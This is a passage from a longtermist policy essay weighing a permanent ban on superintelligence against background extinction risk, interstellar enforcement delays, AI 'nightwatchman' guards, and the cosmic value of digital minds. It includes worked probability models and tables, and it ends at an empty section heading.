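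Aschenbrenner's model could support an argument against a ban on superintelligence, because in it, faster growth shortens the dangerous period. But if the danger comes mainly from discoveries, a civilization that makes fewer of them per century also faces less risk per century. Slower growth would then not increase the total risk before people reached the stars, and it would give them more time to prepare for each discovery.

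The third reason is space settlement. Thorstad replies that a Mars colony would protect people from asteroids, which are a tiny part of the risk, but might not escape a deliberately released pathogen. He accepts that people spread over many light years might be much safer, but he thinks this is many millennia away. On the 1,500-year schedule it would come sooner, and the gain could be large. If each settlement had an independent 9% chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing all of them in that century would be 0.07% with three settlements and less than 0.01% with four. The true figures would be higher, because settlements would share some dangers and might create new ones by fighting.

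Thorstad requires a very large fall in risk because he is testing whether reducing it has astronomical value. Reaching another star requires a much smaller one. Cutting Ord's 9% risk per century to 0.9% would raise the chance of lasting 1,500 years from 24% to 87%. Better institutions and defenses might reduce risk tenfold even if they couldn't reduce it a thousandfold, and the distance between settlements could later provide the rest of the reduction.

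### Superintelligence as protector and threat

Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason, that superintelligence could end the dangerous period by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. If he is right about the other three, this becomes the most important one. The protection against new bioweapons and war that Bostrom hopes for would also take much less time to achieve than interstellar settlement.

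Such protection requires a superintelligence that has the goal of providing it and enough authority to do so. If hostile governments each had a superintelligence, these systems might design new weapons as readily as defenses. AI is also the largest source of extinction risk in both Ord's estimates and the superforecasters'. Building a superintelligence to remove the other risks would therefore first expose humanity to a risk that may be greater than all of them.

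A ban might instead stop AI at a bad point. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping more people produce lethal pathogens or by raising the stakes between rival powers enough to start a major war. He gives this as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist. Under a permanent ban, people would have to live with those systems indefinitely, without a superintelligence to protect them. Governments could also restrict the most dangerous tools, but ban (b) alone wouldn't, since a narrow program that designs viruses is neither general-purpose nor autonomous.

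People could still protect themselves by monitoring laboratories, developing vaccines faster with tool AI and storing food. The sealed habitats that a generation ship needs could also serve as refuges on Earth. A refuge that always held a few hundred people and admitted newcomers only after a long quarantine could outlast most epidemics. Such refuges would make extinction less likely, though they would not prevent a catastrophe.

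### If the transition never comes

A model that Binder published in 2021 makes the choice between these dangers more precise. As Bostrom summarizes it, the model weighs the background risk that builds up each year against the one-off risk of creating superintelligence. Let *S(t)* be the chance that humanity survives until year *t*, and *P(t)* the chance that a superintelligence built in that year is safe. A safe one secures the future and an unsafe one kills everyone, so the chance of success is

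S(t) · P(t)

Waiting improves the odds as long as *P* grows by a larger percentage each year than the background risk. The best time to build is when the two are equal. If the background risk is *b* a year and safety research reduces the risk from superintelligence at a steady rate *k*, people should build it once that risk has fallen to

b / (b + k)

If the background risk is 0.1% a year, which is close to Ord's total without AI, and the risk from superintelligence falls by 10% of its current level each year, waiting improves the overall chance of success until the risk from superintelligence reaches about 1%. If that risk starts at 50%, people would wait 37 years and have a 95% chance of success overall.

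The model assumes that humanity can become secure only through a safe superintelligence. Under that assumption, humanity has no chance if superintelligence never comes, because any constant background risk eventually kills everyone. Even a gamble on superintelligence with terrible odds is then better than waiting forever. Suppose instead that independent settlements around other stars would also make humanity secure, that people can establish them in 1,500 years, and that only extinction could stop them. The chance of success under a permanent ban on superintelligence is then 22% with a background risk of 0.1% a year, and 89% with the superforecasters' 0.8% a century.

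Both figures are lower than what people could achieve by waiting for safety research to succeed and then building superintelligence. A permanent ban looks better only if safety research stalls. If the risk from superintelligence stayed at 90%, a ban would give better odds on either estimate of background risk. At 50%, it would give worse odds on Ord's estimate and better odds on the superforecasters'. Those estimates differ mostly because of engineered pandemics and dangers that nobody has yet identified, so much depends on how large those risks are.

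### Inventions that destroy their inventors

All of these calculations assume a constant background risk, but a single discovery could raise it sharply. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

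His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments can't keep the secret, because physicists elsewhere will discover it too, and they can't confiscate all the glass and metal. Suppose one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, would destroy civilization given the chance. Probably none of them would have the necessary skills if only one person in 100,000 did, but about eight would if one person in a hundred did.

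Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or anything equally bad, such as economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

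Devastation in this sense is far milder than extinction, so people might be able to rebuild. But they might also rediscover the same technology each time, and civilization could then be stuck below the level needed for starships without ever dying out. It would escape this cycle if someone found a defense, if a group reached another star before anyone rediscovered the technology, or if governments became able to prevent misuse.

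Bostrom thinks that dealing with such inventions in general would require constant worldwide surveillance and much stronger global governance. More limited measures could help with particular threats. In biology, for example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, and the machines would not be sold to anyone else. A civilization under a ban on superintelligence could do this too, but human officials and narrow programs would have to do the monitoring.

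The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable to its own inventions and warned about the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance. His doubt is reasonable, because no civilization has yet destroyed itself with something it invented. But that record is short, and one such invention would be enough to make the hypothesis true.

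Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that new technologies build on earlier ones rather than being drawn at random, so researchers could map the possibilities in advance, find the dangerous branches and avoid them. A civilization willing to spend centuries on this would have an advantage over one racing ahead. But the researchers would face the same difficulty as the physicists in Bostrom's story, who can't explain what to avoid without revealing how to do it. A permanent ban on superintelligence would also be easier to enforce than bans on many of the technologies Ćirković has in mind, at least while advanced AI requires large numbers of specialized chips, because biological weapons may need only ordinary laboratory equipment.

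Ćirković also worries about how surveillance would affect the people living under it, and proposes that totalitarianism creates many of the people who would want to destroy civilization. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, for example, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and a free society can produce such people too. But if he is right, a government that enforced a ban by watching everyone could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilization.

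## Whether a ban could hold across many star systems

On Earth, governments could enforce a ban on superintelligence by monitoring chip factories and data centers and shutting down any illegal project before it finished. This works only if inspectors can arrive in time. Once people live around other stars, a government at home would learn of a violation years later and need far longer to respond. It could trust the colonies to keep the ban and risk that one of them won't, forbid anyone to settle beyond the reach of its police, or send police with the settlers to enforce the ban for as long as the colony lasted.

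### A response that arrives a century late

Suppose a colony 10 light years away builds a superintelligence. The news takes 10 years to reach Earth. If a ship leaves immediately at a tenth of the speed of light, it needs another 100 years, so it arrives 110 years after the violation. For a colony *d* light years away and a ship traveling at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the delay in years is

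delay = d + d/v

| Distance of the colony | Response at light speed | Ship at 10% of light speed | Ship at 1% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light years (Proxima Centauri) | 8.4 years | 46 years | 424 years |
| 10 light years | 20 years | 110 years | 1,010 years |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 11,000 years | 101,000 years |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 27.5 million years | 253 million years |

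Even these delays are optimistic, because they assume that someone on Earth recognizes the violation as soon as the light arrives. From space, computers running different kinds of programs probably look much alike, according to *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Earth would probably have to rely on informants in the colony.

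A delay of 110 years is longer than the whole history of AI. Researchers named the field in 1956, only 70 years before AI agents began solving famous problems in mathematics, and a colony would start with far more knowledge than they had. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That entire delay would pass before news from the colony reached Earth. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project thinks people can slow superintelligence but can't stave it off. That view concerns a world where inspectors can fly to any data center within a day or so.

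A hostile superintelligence wouldn't have to wait for the ship, either. If it launched probes at half the speed of light five years after the violation, they would reach the solar system in year 25, when Earth's ship would have covered 1.5 light years.

A young colony of a few thousand settlers probably couldn't make the advanced chips needed to break the ban. But a colony that can build its own starships and continue settling the galaxy can presumably make those chips too.

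In about 96% of the reachable galaxies, no response from Earth to a violation could ever arrive, even on ships that traveled at the speed of light. Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years is for a single trip at that speed, starting now. A response takes three trips, because settlers must travel out, news of the violation must come back, and enforcers must then travel out. There is time for all three only within a third of Ord's radius, which contains one twenty-seventh of the volume.

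### Staying within reach

Historical empires give a rough idea of how large a policed civilization could be. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that they held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a 19th-century ship took to sail from England to Australia. In three months, light travels about a seventeenth of the way to the nearest star. British soldiers could also travel about as fast as the news, while an interstellar government's forces could not. Nobody knows how quickly control weakens as the delay grows, but on this precedent the police could cover only the solar system. The forum essay *Far coordination* similarly concludes that policing may work for an interplanetary civilization but not for an interstellar one without some way to coordinate over such distances.

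Hanson, in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, expects a future world government to see that independent interstellar colonies could undo its regulations at home, which might cover economic competition, population growth and changes in values. He expects it to either prohibit interstellar colonies or try to control them tightly. Hanson thinks tight control would be very hard, because distant colonists can't wait for permission from the center or take part in its decisions as equals. A single group that escaped and kept expanding could undo all earlier success at control.

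Space law relies on supervision that distance would make impractical. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to supervise their private missions continuously and to let other countries' representatives visit installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies. In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Haqq-Misra (2023) doubts that governments could continuously monitor even a settlement on Mars, and thinks sending an inspector to another star may be infeasible.

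A civilization that stayed at home could still send narrow machines to other stars to collect energy or materials and ship them back. These outposts would have no inhabitants who could change their minds about the ban. But the cargo would have to travel back through expanding space. Even at the speed of light, it could reach home only from galaxies within half of Ord's radius, so at least seven-eighths of the endowment would be lost.

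### More settlements, more chances of disaster

Spreading out protects people from disasters that strike one planet at a time, but Jordan Stone, a doctoral student, argued in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that it increases the danger from disasters that can spread between stars. Stone listed several that might destroy a civilization of any size. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a small region of space drops into a more stable state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying all matter on the way. Another is a swarm of self-replicating probes designed to kill. If any settlement could start such a disaster, even a tiny chance per settlement becomes close to certainty over enough settlements and time.

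Stone concluded that people would need a system of government that spread at least as fast as they did and that nobody could overthrow or evade. It would have to know every route to such a disaster, see anyone attempting one, and be able to stop them. He said this basically describes God, and thought people might need at least a superintelligence before the first colonists left. He later explained that "probably" in his title meant a little over 50%.

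Ord, who commented on Stone's essay, had long known that extra settlements don't help against disasters that strike all of them together, but he hadn't noticed that each one also adds a place for such a disaster to begin. With 100 billion settled systems, a civilization would face as much of this risk every century as a single system would in 100 billion centuries. Reducing the risk to 1% a century might not be hard for a single system, but to keep the total at 1%, each of 100 billion systems would have to reduce its own risk to about one in ten trillion.

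He illustrated the trade-off with a simple model. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. Survivors can resettle a dead planet, so civilization ends only if all the planets fail in the same century or one of them destroys the rest. For a small number of planets *n*, the risk per century is roughly

0.1ⁿ + n / 1,000,000

In Ord's example, the risk per century falls from 10% with one planet to 1% with two, and is lowest, at about 7 in a million, with six. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is 63%. Ord chose these numbers arbitrarily, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values.

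One good reply to Stone is that the chances aren't independent. As the commenter Michael St Jules pointed out, people don't know how vulnerable the world is, and a world that isn't vulnerable to some disaster will survive any number of attempts to cause it. Forethought reports Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that the most advanced technology possible would let someone deliberately trigger vacuum decay. If he is right, the total risk of someone doing so can't exceed about 25%, however many stars people settle.

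Lukas Finnveden, who has written about how AI could make institutions permanent, replied that defenders may have the advantage against many of the other dangers. To destroy something light years away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a very small target, which can dodge by moving unpredictably. He also expected people to have very smart AI, and plenty of time to use it, before they spread far. Another commenter also expected superintelligence to come first and called these disasters unacknowledged tail risks. A civilization under a permanent ban would still benefit from any defensive advantage, but it couldn't count on a superintelligence to solve the problem.

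The replies about physics and defense also do little to protect the ban. Physics almost certainly permits superintelligence, so it doesn't guarantee a low chance that someone builds one, and a settlement that is easy to defend is also hard to inspect by force. Extra planets don't provide the backup they do in Ord's model, because the ban fails if even one planet in a hundred builds a superintelligence. If each settlement had a one-in-10,000 chance per century of breaking the ban, there would be a violation about once every thousand years among a thousand settlements, and about once a year among a million.

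The odds of a ban holding could be worse than that, because the people most eager to leave may be those who dislike the rules at home. Forethought quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who praised outer space as a "limitless possibility for escape from world politics."

Without enforcement, a ban would depend on colonies choosing to keep it. If superintelligence reliably killed whoever built it, every colony would have a selfish reason to abstain, and scientists everywhere might discover this independently. But if research eventually made superintelligence safe, the same self-interest would lead colonies to build it.

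Ord suggested limiting what settlements can do. They might have no people, or people who live happily with simple technology, or people in virtual worlds who can't affect anything outside. But Stone Age people also had simple technology, and their descendants developed it further. Something would have to keep the inhabitants from advancing, or from getting out of their virtual world, and it would have to last as long as the ban.

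### Why institutions drift

Human institutions rarely keep a rule unchanged for even a few centuries. The Catholic Church has lasted almost 2,000 years, but it no longer condemns ordinary lending at interest, as it did in the Middle Ages. Founders die, and their successors want different things. Written rules can't cover every case, so each generation has to reinterpret them. Rulers also depend on officials and soldiers who may refuse to obey.

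Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove these causes of change. An institution could digitally store an AI that understood a rule in detail, with enough error-corrected copies to preserve it almost indefinitely. When a new case came up, the institution could start an unaltered copy and ask how the rule applied. It could also reset any working copy whose goals had begun to shift. Because AIs could do the work of officials and soldiers, the institution wouldn't need each new generation of people to cooperate.

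"AGI and Lock-In" concludes that an institution built on artificial general intelligence could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This assumes that people can give an AI the goals they intend and that the institution begins with enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger on Earth. Even if both assumptions hold, aliens could still overthrow it.

The main appeal for a civilization spread across many stars is that identical copies of an AI could enforce the same rule everywhere without waiting for orders. In the earlier *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky listed this kind of permanence among the weakest parts of his case for the importance of the present century, and admitted that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* gives a much fuller argument, but it is still theoretical. Electronic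 computers are less than a century old, so nobody has kept a computer system faithful to its purpose for even that long.

### A guard on every ship

Forethought proposes roughly this use of AI. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" with enough power to overrule everyone in the new colony. It would audit the colony's computers, prevent anyone from building a rival superintelligence, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. Otherwise it would mostly leave people alone, enforcing only a short code against seizing others' property, destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering. The nightwatchmen would have to go with the first dangerous probes, since a colony with a head start might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that came later.

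Forethought acknowledges that the plan has serious drawbacks. People might lock in a bad code, and a flaw shared by all the guards could endanger every colony at once. The guards might also have to watch every large industrial site. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce nothing beyond the code.

A permanent ban on superintelligence can't use these guards, because each of them is a superintelligence. Whether it could use something weaker depends on the kind of ban.

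Ban (a), which forbids only superintelligence, would allow AI guards of about human level. These might be enough, since they would only have to stop people from building a superintelligence, not defeat one, and they could control the colony's chip factories from its founding. But a large force of fast guards might itself count as a superintelligence by MIRI's definition, and a guard clever enough to recognize every new way of building a superintelligence could also build one. People would also have to be confident that the guards' goals would stay fixed for millions of years. Anyone who could guarantee that would have solved a large part of the problem that makes superintelligence dangerous, which would weaken the case for a permanent ban.

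Ban (b), which also forbids autonomous, general-purpose AI agents, rules out these guards but allows digital minds. An emulated inspector could restart from the same stored copy every year, so it would never grow old or come to sympathize with the colonists. It would need a briefing on everything that had happened since the copy was made, and whoever wrote the briefing could mislead it. This life would be cruel unless the person had freely agreed to it.

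Living guards would be fully subject to drift. Freitas suggested in *Xenology* that a galactic government could place outposts and supply depots near settled systems and direct warships there by remote control. This would shorten the warships' journey, but an outpost with a permanent human crew is another settlement. The guards would have children who had never seen Earth, and one reader of Hanson's essay asked why guards would keep obeying a distant government that needed generations to resupply them.

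Narrow monitoring programs look more promising, and every version of the ban allows them. Jacob Watts, another commenter on Stone's essay, imagined monitors that looked only for dangerous projects, instantly deleted everything else they saw, and watched advanced laboratories much more closely than farms. Stone worried that help might come too late if someone could trigger vacuum decay in a moment. There would be more time to stop a superintelligence, at least while building one required large chip factories and months of computing. A monitoring program could count chips, measure electricity use and alert the local police.

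A narrow program that monitors for violations could work well against a few lawbreakers in a colony that supported the ban. It would work less well against a new method of building superintelligence with little hardware, because it could look only for the signs its designers knew about. Updates from Earth would take years to reach even the nearest colonies and would never reach some of the farthest galaxies.

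The monitors would be nearly useless if the colony as a whole changed its mind, because the colonists would maintain them and could switch them off. To keep working despite this, the monitors would have to repair themselves, detect deception, and use force against an entire society for as long as it existed. A machine that could do all this would be the kind of agent that ban (b) forbids.

### When the ban lapses

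If people settle the galaxy and one colony later breaks the ban, superintelligence still arrives, only later and in a place that nobody on Earth chose. The colony that builds it might be the most reckless of millions. If the superintelligence were hostile, its probes could overtake slower human settlers and take over much of what they had built, although galaxies too far away for the probes to reach would be safe. If it had good goals, it might protect the other settlements from a worse one. The ban would still have delayed superintelligence, possibly for a very long time, and researchers at home could use the delay to work out how to build it safely and broadcast the answer, which would reach a colony long before any warship could.

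A permanent ban and full settlement may therefore be incompatible. Governments could probably make a ban last longest by keeping everyone in the solar system, but they would give up almost all of the endowment. To have both, they would need guards that kept enforcing the ban for millions of years without help from home. Ban (a) might allow such guards, and so might ban (b) if emulated people could serve as guards. Ban (c), which also forbids digital minds, leaves only narrow monitors and human guards succeeded by their descendants.

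A conditional ban largely avoids this problem, because people could stay close enough for the ban to be enforced until they knew how to build superintelligence safely. They would lose almost none of the endowment even if they waited 10,000 years.

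## How much value a permanent ban would forfeit

Even if people settled billions of galaxies under a permanent, universal ban on superintelligence, they might get very little of the value those galaxies could hold, because the number of lives a star can support depends heavily on whether its inhabitants have bodies or run on computers. Bans (a) and (b) allow digital minds, such as emulations of human brains, but ban (c) doesn't.

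### Counting future lives

Bostrom gave the best-known estimates in *Superintelligence*, and the forum post *How big is the cosmic endowment* reprints them. He calculated that probes traveling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10²⁰ stars. If a tenth of those stars have a planet that people could make habitable, and each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, the total is about 10³⁵ lives of 100 years each.

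People could also live in space, on the inner surfaces of rotating cylinders like those the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in the 1970s. These could give a civilization far more room than planets, raising Bostrom's estimate to about 10⁴³ lives. Digital minds would raise it further. Solar collectors around a star like the Sun could power about 10⁴⁷ computer operations a second, and Bostrom assumed an emulated brain needs about 10¹⁸, so each star could run 10²⁹ minds at once. Over the lifetimes of all the reachable stars, *Superintelligence 8* puts the total at 10⁸⁵ operations, enough for 10⁵⁸ lives of 100 subjective years. If a brain needs 10²⁰ operations a second, as Hein assumed, the number of lives falls to 10⁵⁶.

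Ships limited to half the speed of light would reach only about 3% as many stars.

| Who lives there | Lives, with ships at 99% of light speed | Lives, with ships at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| People on planets | 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³³ |
| People in rotating habitats | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Digital minds | 10⁵⁸ | 3 × 10⁵⁶ |

On these numbers, slow ships divide the total by about 35, while doing without digital minds divides it by a thousand trillion.

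The second figure is probably much too large. Bostrom meant all his estimates as lower bounds, but his estimate for biological people was far more cautious than his estimate for computers. His 10⁴³ lives is about 5 × 10²² per star, which would leave nearly all the starlight unused. Newberry (2021) warns in *How many lives does the future hold?* against treating the ratio between Bostrom's totals as a general rule about how efficient digital minds are.

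Newberry based both kinds of estimate on energy. Earth can support about 11 billion people on the sunlight it receives, and the Sun gives off about two billion times as much, so the solar system could support about 2 × 10¹⁹ people at a time. For digital minds, Newberry assumed that 1% of the Sun's output was available and that each mind needed 20 watts, like a human brain. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) took the first three rows of the following table from Newberry's work, and the last row comes directly from Newberry.

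| Region settled | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar system | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| All reachable galaxies | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

The biological figures in the last two rows seem to contain an arithmetic mistake. Newberry multiplies the solar system's 2 × 10¹⁹ people by the number of stars in the Milky Way, at least 100 billion. The product is 2 × 10³⁰, but Newberry gives 10²⁵. Correcting this raises the biological totals to about 10⁴¹ lives for the Milky Way and 10⁵⁰ for all reachable galaxies. The number of digital lives is then about 10,000 times the number of biological lives, instead of a billion times.

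A factor of 10,000 also makes more sense because it follows from the energy each life uses. In Newberry's estimate, each biological person gets about 16 million watts of sunlight, most of which never reaches a crop. Each digital mind takes up about 2,000 watts of starlight, because digital minds use only 1% of it. If both could use the same share of the light, the factor would be about 800,000. More efficient farming would reduce the factor.

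Even by the smallest of these factors, a civilization under ban (c) that settled every reachable galaxy without digital minds would have about one ten-thousandth of the lives it could have had. It probably wouldn't settle every galaxy, since living crews have little hope of getting far beyond the Milky Way. If it filled only the Milky Way, it would have about one ten-trillionth of the possible lives.

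### Whether digital minds would have welfare

Counting digital lives makes sense only if those lives can go well or badly for the minds living them. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind support the idea that consciousness is not essentially biological, so a computer could have it. Newberry considers digital persons somewhat less likely than AGI, because a machine could match human abilities without being a person in the moral sense. A brain emulation seems more likely to be conscious than most AI, since it would copy the organization of a brain known to be conscious. But copying the organization won't be enough if consciousness depends on the chemistry of living cells.

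Doubt about whether digital minds have welfare does little to strengthen the case for ban (c). If there is only a 1% chance that they do, Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives become an expected 10⁵⁶, which is still ten trillion times his figure for people in habitats. Greaves and MacAskill observe that the largest scenario a person takes at all seriously tends to dominate the expected total. They sympathize with people who distrust such arguments, so they also test their case for longtermism on an estimate of only 10¹⁴ future lives, which gives no weight to digital sentience or space settlement. If that estimate is right, a permanent ban would cause no cosmic loss.

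A civilization could also make the opposite mistake and fill the galaxies with computers that feel nothing. Ban (c) would prevent it from giving half the stars to biological people and half to digital minds, a precaution that would limit the loss to about half the possible value, whichever view of consciousness was true.

One commenter on *How big is the cosmic endowment* objects to measuring the future in human lives. Digital minds might be nearly immortal, easy to copy and capable of much stronger feelings than ours, or they might form swarms in which no individual has a separate life. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom call a mind that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". If such minds are possible, the endowment could be worth much more than 10⁵⁸ ordinary lives. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't necessarily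 exclude them, because a mind could be extraordinarily happy without being superintelligent, but people might need a superintelligence's help to design them.

### Whether a ban could stop at digital minds

Bans (a) and (b) would keep most of the possible lives if people could develop digital minds without ever building superintelligence, but that restraint may not last.

Some of the difficulty comes before the first emulation runs. *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group as *Superintelligence 8*, discusses whether researchers could copy a brain's low-level workings without much understanding of how it thinks, or would need advanced neuroscience. If they need the neuroscience, they will learn much of what it takes to design an artificial mind from scratch. Even without it, they will end up with a brain they can pause, copy and alter, which would be an excellent tool for studying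 intelligence.

The number of minds is a bigger problem, because a modest data center full of fast emulations might already count as a superintelligence by MIRI's definition. Governments could forbid emulations to run faster than a biological brain. This would sacrifice almost no life, because the same computers could run two minds at normal speed instead of one at double speed, for the same number of subjective years. A speed limit would still leave room for 10²⁹ minds around a single star, more than ten billion billion times the present population of Earth. If one in a trillion of them secretly worked on superintelligence, that would be 10¹⁷ researchers.

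Governments could watch digital minds far more closely than they can watch biological humans, since whoever runs the computers could in principle read every memory. With enough emulated inspectors, this surveillance might be able to enforce the ban. But nearly everyone who ever lived would then have no private thoughts, and many people would consider such lives much less valuable. Emulated people might also want better memories or quicker reasoning, and at some point the ban would have to stop them from improving themselves.

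A ban that allows more digital minds lets people use more of the endowment, but it is harder to maintain. Somebody may eventually break bans (a) and (b), which would make them long delays rather than permanent bans.

### A rule for comparing the options

Let *p* be the chance that a civilization reaches the endowment, and *f* the share of the best achievable value that it gets if it does. A permanent ban is better than building superintelligence if

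p(ban) × f(ban) > p(SI) × f(SI)

where SI stands for superintelligence. Forethought's *Supplement* uses a similar model, in which the value of the future is the chance of surviving multiplied by how good the future will be if people survive.

Suppose that *p*(ban) is 30% and a superintelligence secures the whole value of the endowment unless it causes a catastrophe, so *f*(SI) is 1. In the following cases, *p*(SI) is the chance that it doesn't cause a catastrophe.

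| Civilization under the ban | f(ban) | The ban is better if p(SI) is below |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds, ships at 99% of light speed | 1 | 30% |
| Digital minds, ships at 50% of light speed | 0.028 | 0.84% |
| No digital minds, using the corrected version of Newberry's figures | 0.0001 | 0.003% |
| No digital minds, using Bostrom's figures | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 3,300 trillion |

In the first case, people who put the risk from superintelligence at 90% should prefer a permanent ban, but those who put it at 10% should not. In the second, the ban is better only if the risk is above 99.16%, so even most pessimists should prefer to take that risk. In the last two, the ban is almost never better if value is proportional to the number of lives.

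Even if the civilization were certain to survive and complete the voyage, the threshold in the second row would rise only to 2.8%. The share of value that people could obtain therefore matters more than the chance of arrival, except when that share is already large.

The share *f* can be understood as a gamble. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) counts one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 chance of the first, with near-term extinction otherwise, is preferable to a guarantee of the second. By the same reasoning, an *f* of 10⁻¹⁵ means that one chance in a thousand trillion of a digital future, with extinction otherwise, is as good as a guarantee that happy people will fill billions of galaxies. Few people would accept that gamble. Those who reject it either don't think value is proportional to the number of lives or don't think tiny chances of huge gains should decide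 such questions.

### Waiting and then building it

"Never" also has to compete with "later". The expected value of superintelligence after a delay is

chance of surviving the wait × p(SI) at the end × f(SI) × share of galaxies still reachable

The last factor is almost exactly 1 for any wait of a thousand years or less. Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of going well today and would have a 95% chance after a century of safety research, with no improvement after that. The results then depend mostly on the background risk. The table uses Ord's estimate of 9% a century and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.8%, and keeps the 1,500-year schedule for settling other stars under a permanent ban.

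| Choice | Expected share of value at 9% risk a century | At 0.8% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 50% | 50% |
| Build after 100 years | 86% | 94% |
| Build after 1,000 years | 37% | 88% |
| Never build, f(ban) = 1 | 24% | 89% |
| Never build, f(ban) = 0.028 | 0.7% | 2.5% |

Waiting a century is the best choice in both columns. If background risk is low, waiting a thousand years forfeits little more value. Never building superintelligence also comes close to the best result at low background risk, but only in the optimistic case where people obtain everything without it.

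A delay could become permanent by accident. Suppose people plan to wait a century, the background risk is 9%, and a permanent ban would be worth nothing. Waiting would be better than building at once if the chance of the ban becoming permanent was below 42%. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* estimates a 1% to 10% chance that AGI never arrives, which is well below that limit. People who think superintelligence has a 90% chance of going well have much less to gain from waiting. At the lower background risk, a century's wait would be worthwhile for them only if the chance of the ban becoming permanent was below about 4.5%. At the higher background risk, it wouldn't be worthwhile at all.

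The forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues for thinking in terms of a thousand years. It rejects the objection that other man-made dangers would destroy humanity during a pause, because a successful pause would itself be strong evidence that humanity could handle those dangers. The essay is right that the probabilities are connected, so a forecaster should not combine the survival odds of a badly divided world with the assumption that the same world enforces a global ban for centuries. But a successful pause would be only partial evidence, because biology laboratories are harder to police than chip factories.

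Waiting a century would lose almost no value by a longtermist's standards, but nearly everyone who had to agree to the wait would die before it ended. When Bostrom counted only the life expectancy of people alive today, the best delay was usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk was very high and safety research was slow. MacAskill proposes, among other things, slowing the development of superintelligence and making important commitments explicitly temporary, which would at least make an accidental permanent ban less likely.

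### If more lives don't add proportionally more value

The case against ban (c) depends on counting each additional life as equally valuable, however many there already are. But value might grow more slowly than the population. For example, it could be proportional to the tenth root of the number of lives, so ten billion times as many lives would be worth only ten times as much. Or it could be proportional to the logarithm of the number, so each tenfold increase in lives would add the same amount of value.

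The following table gives the share of value that different civilizations would obtain, compared with 10⁵⁸ digital lives.

| How value grows | Digital minds, slow ships (3 × 10⁵⁶ lives) | People in habitats (10⁴³) | People who stay on Earth (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to lives | 3% | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| With the tenth root | 70% | 3% | 0.004% |
| With the logarithm | 97% | 74% | 24% |

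With the logarithm and a 30% chance of reaching the endowment, ban (c) is better than building superintelligence if *p*(SI) is below 22%, assuming people would fill all the reachable galaxies. With the tenth root, the ban is better only if *p*(SI) is below about 1%.

Defending ban (c) this way makes the cosmic endowment less important. On the logarithmic view, a civilization that never left Earth would still obtain almost a quarter of the possible value, so staying there would be hard to describe as comparable to extinction. To defend ban (c) and keep the longtermist's concern about empty galaxies, one would have to assume that value grows quickly up to roughly 10⁴³ lives and then slows sharply. It is hard to think of a reason, other than convenience, for the slowdown to start there.

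On the total view in population ethics, each life adds whatever well-being it contains. On critical-level views, a life adds value only if its well-being exceeds some positive level, and it subtracts value if it falls short. *Better Futures* points out that a future of happy but very short-lived minds could then be worse than nothing. A company might, for example, create such minds for a single task and switch them off afterward. Someone with a critical-level view might therefore support ban (c) because it prevents most of the lives in Bostrom's count.

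A small share of the possible value can still be very large. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against imagining that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best achievable value would be barren or hollow. Our own world with all harm and pain removed might be no better than such a future. *Better Futures* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free and at peace. A permanent ban could lead to such a utopia, and its inhabitants might never feel that anything was missing.

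### How well anyone would use the endowment

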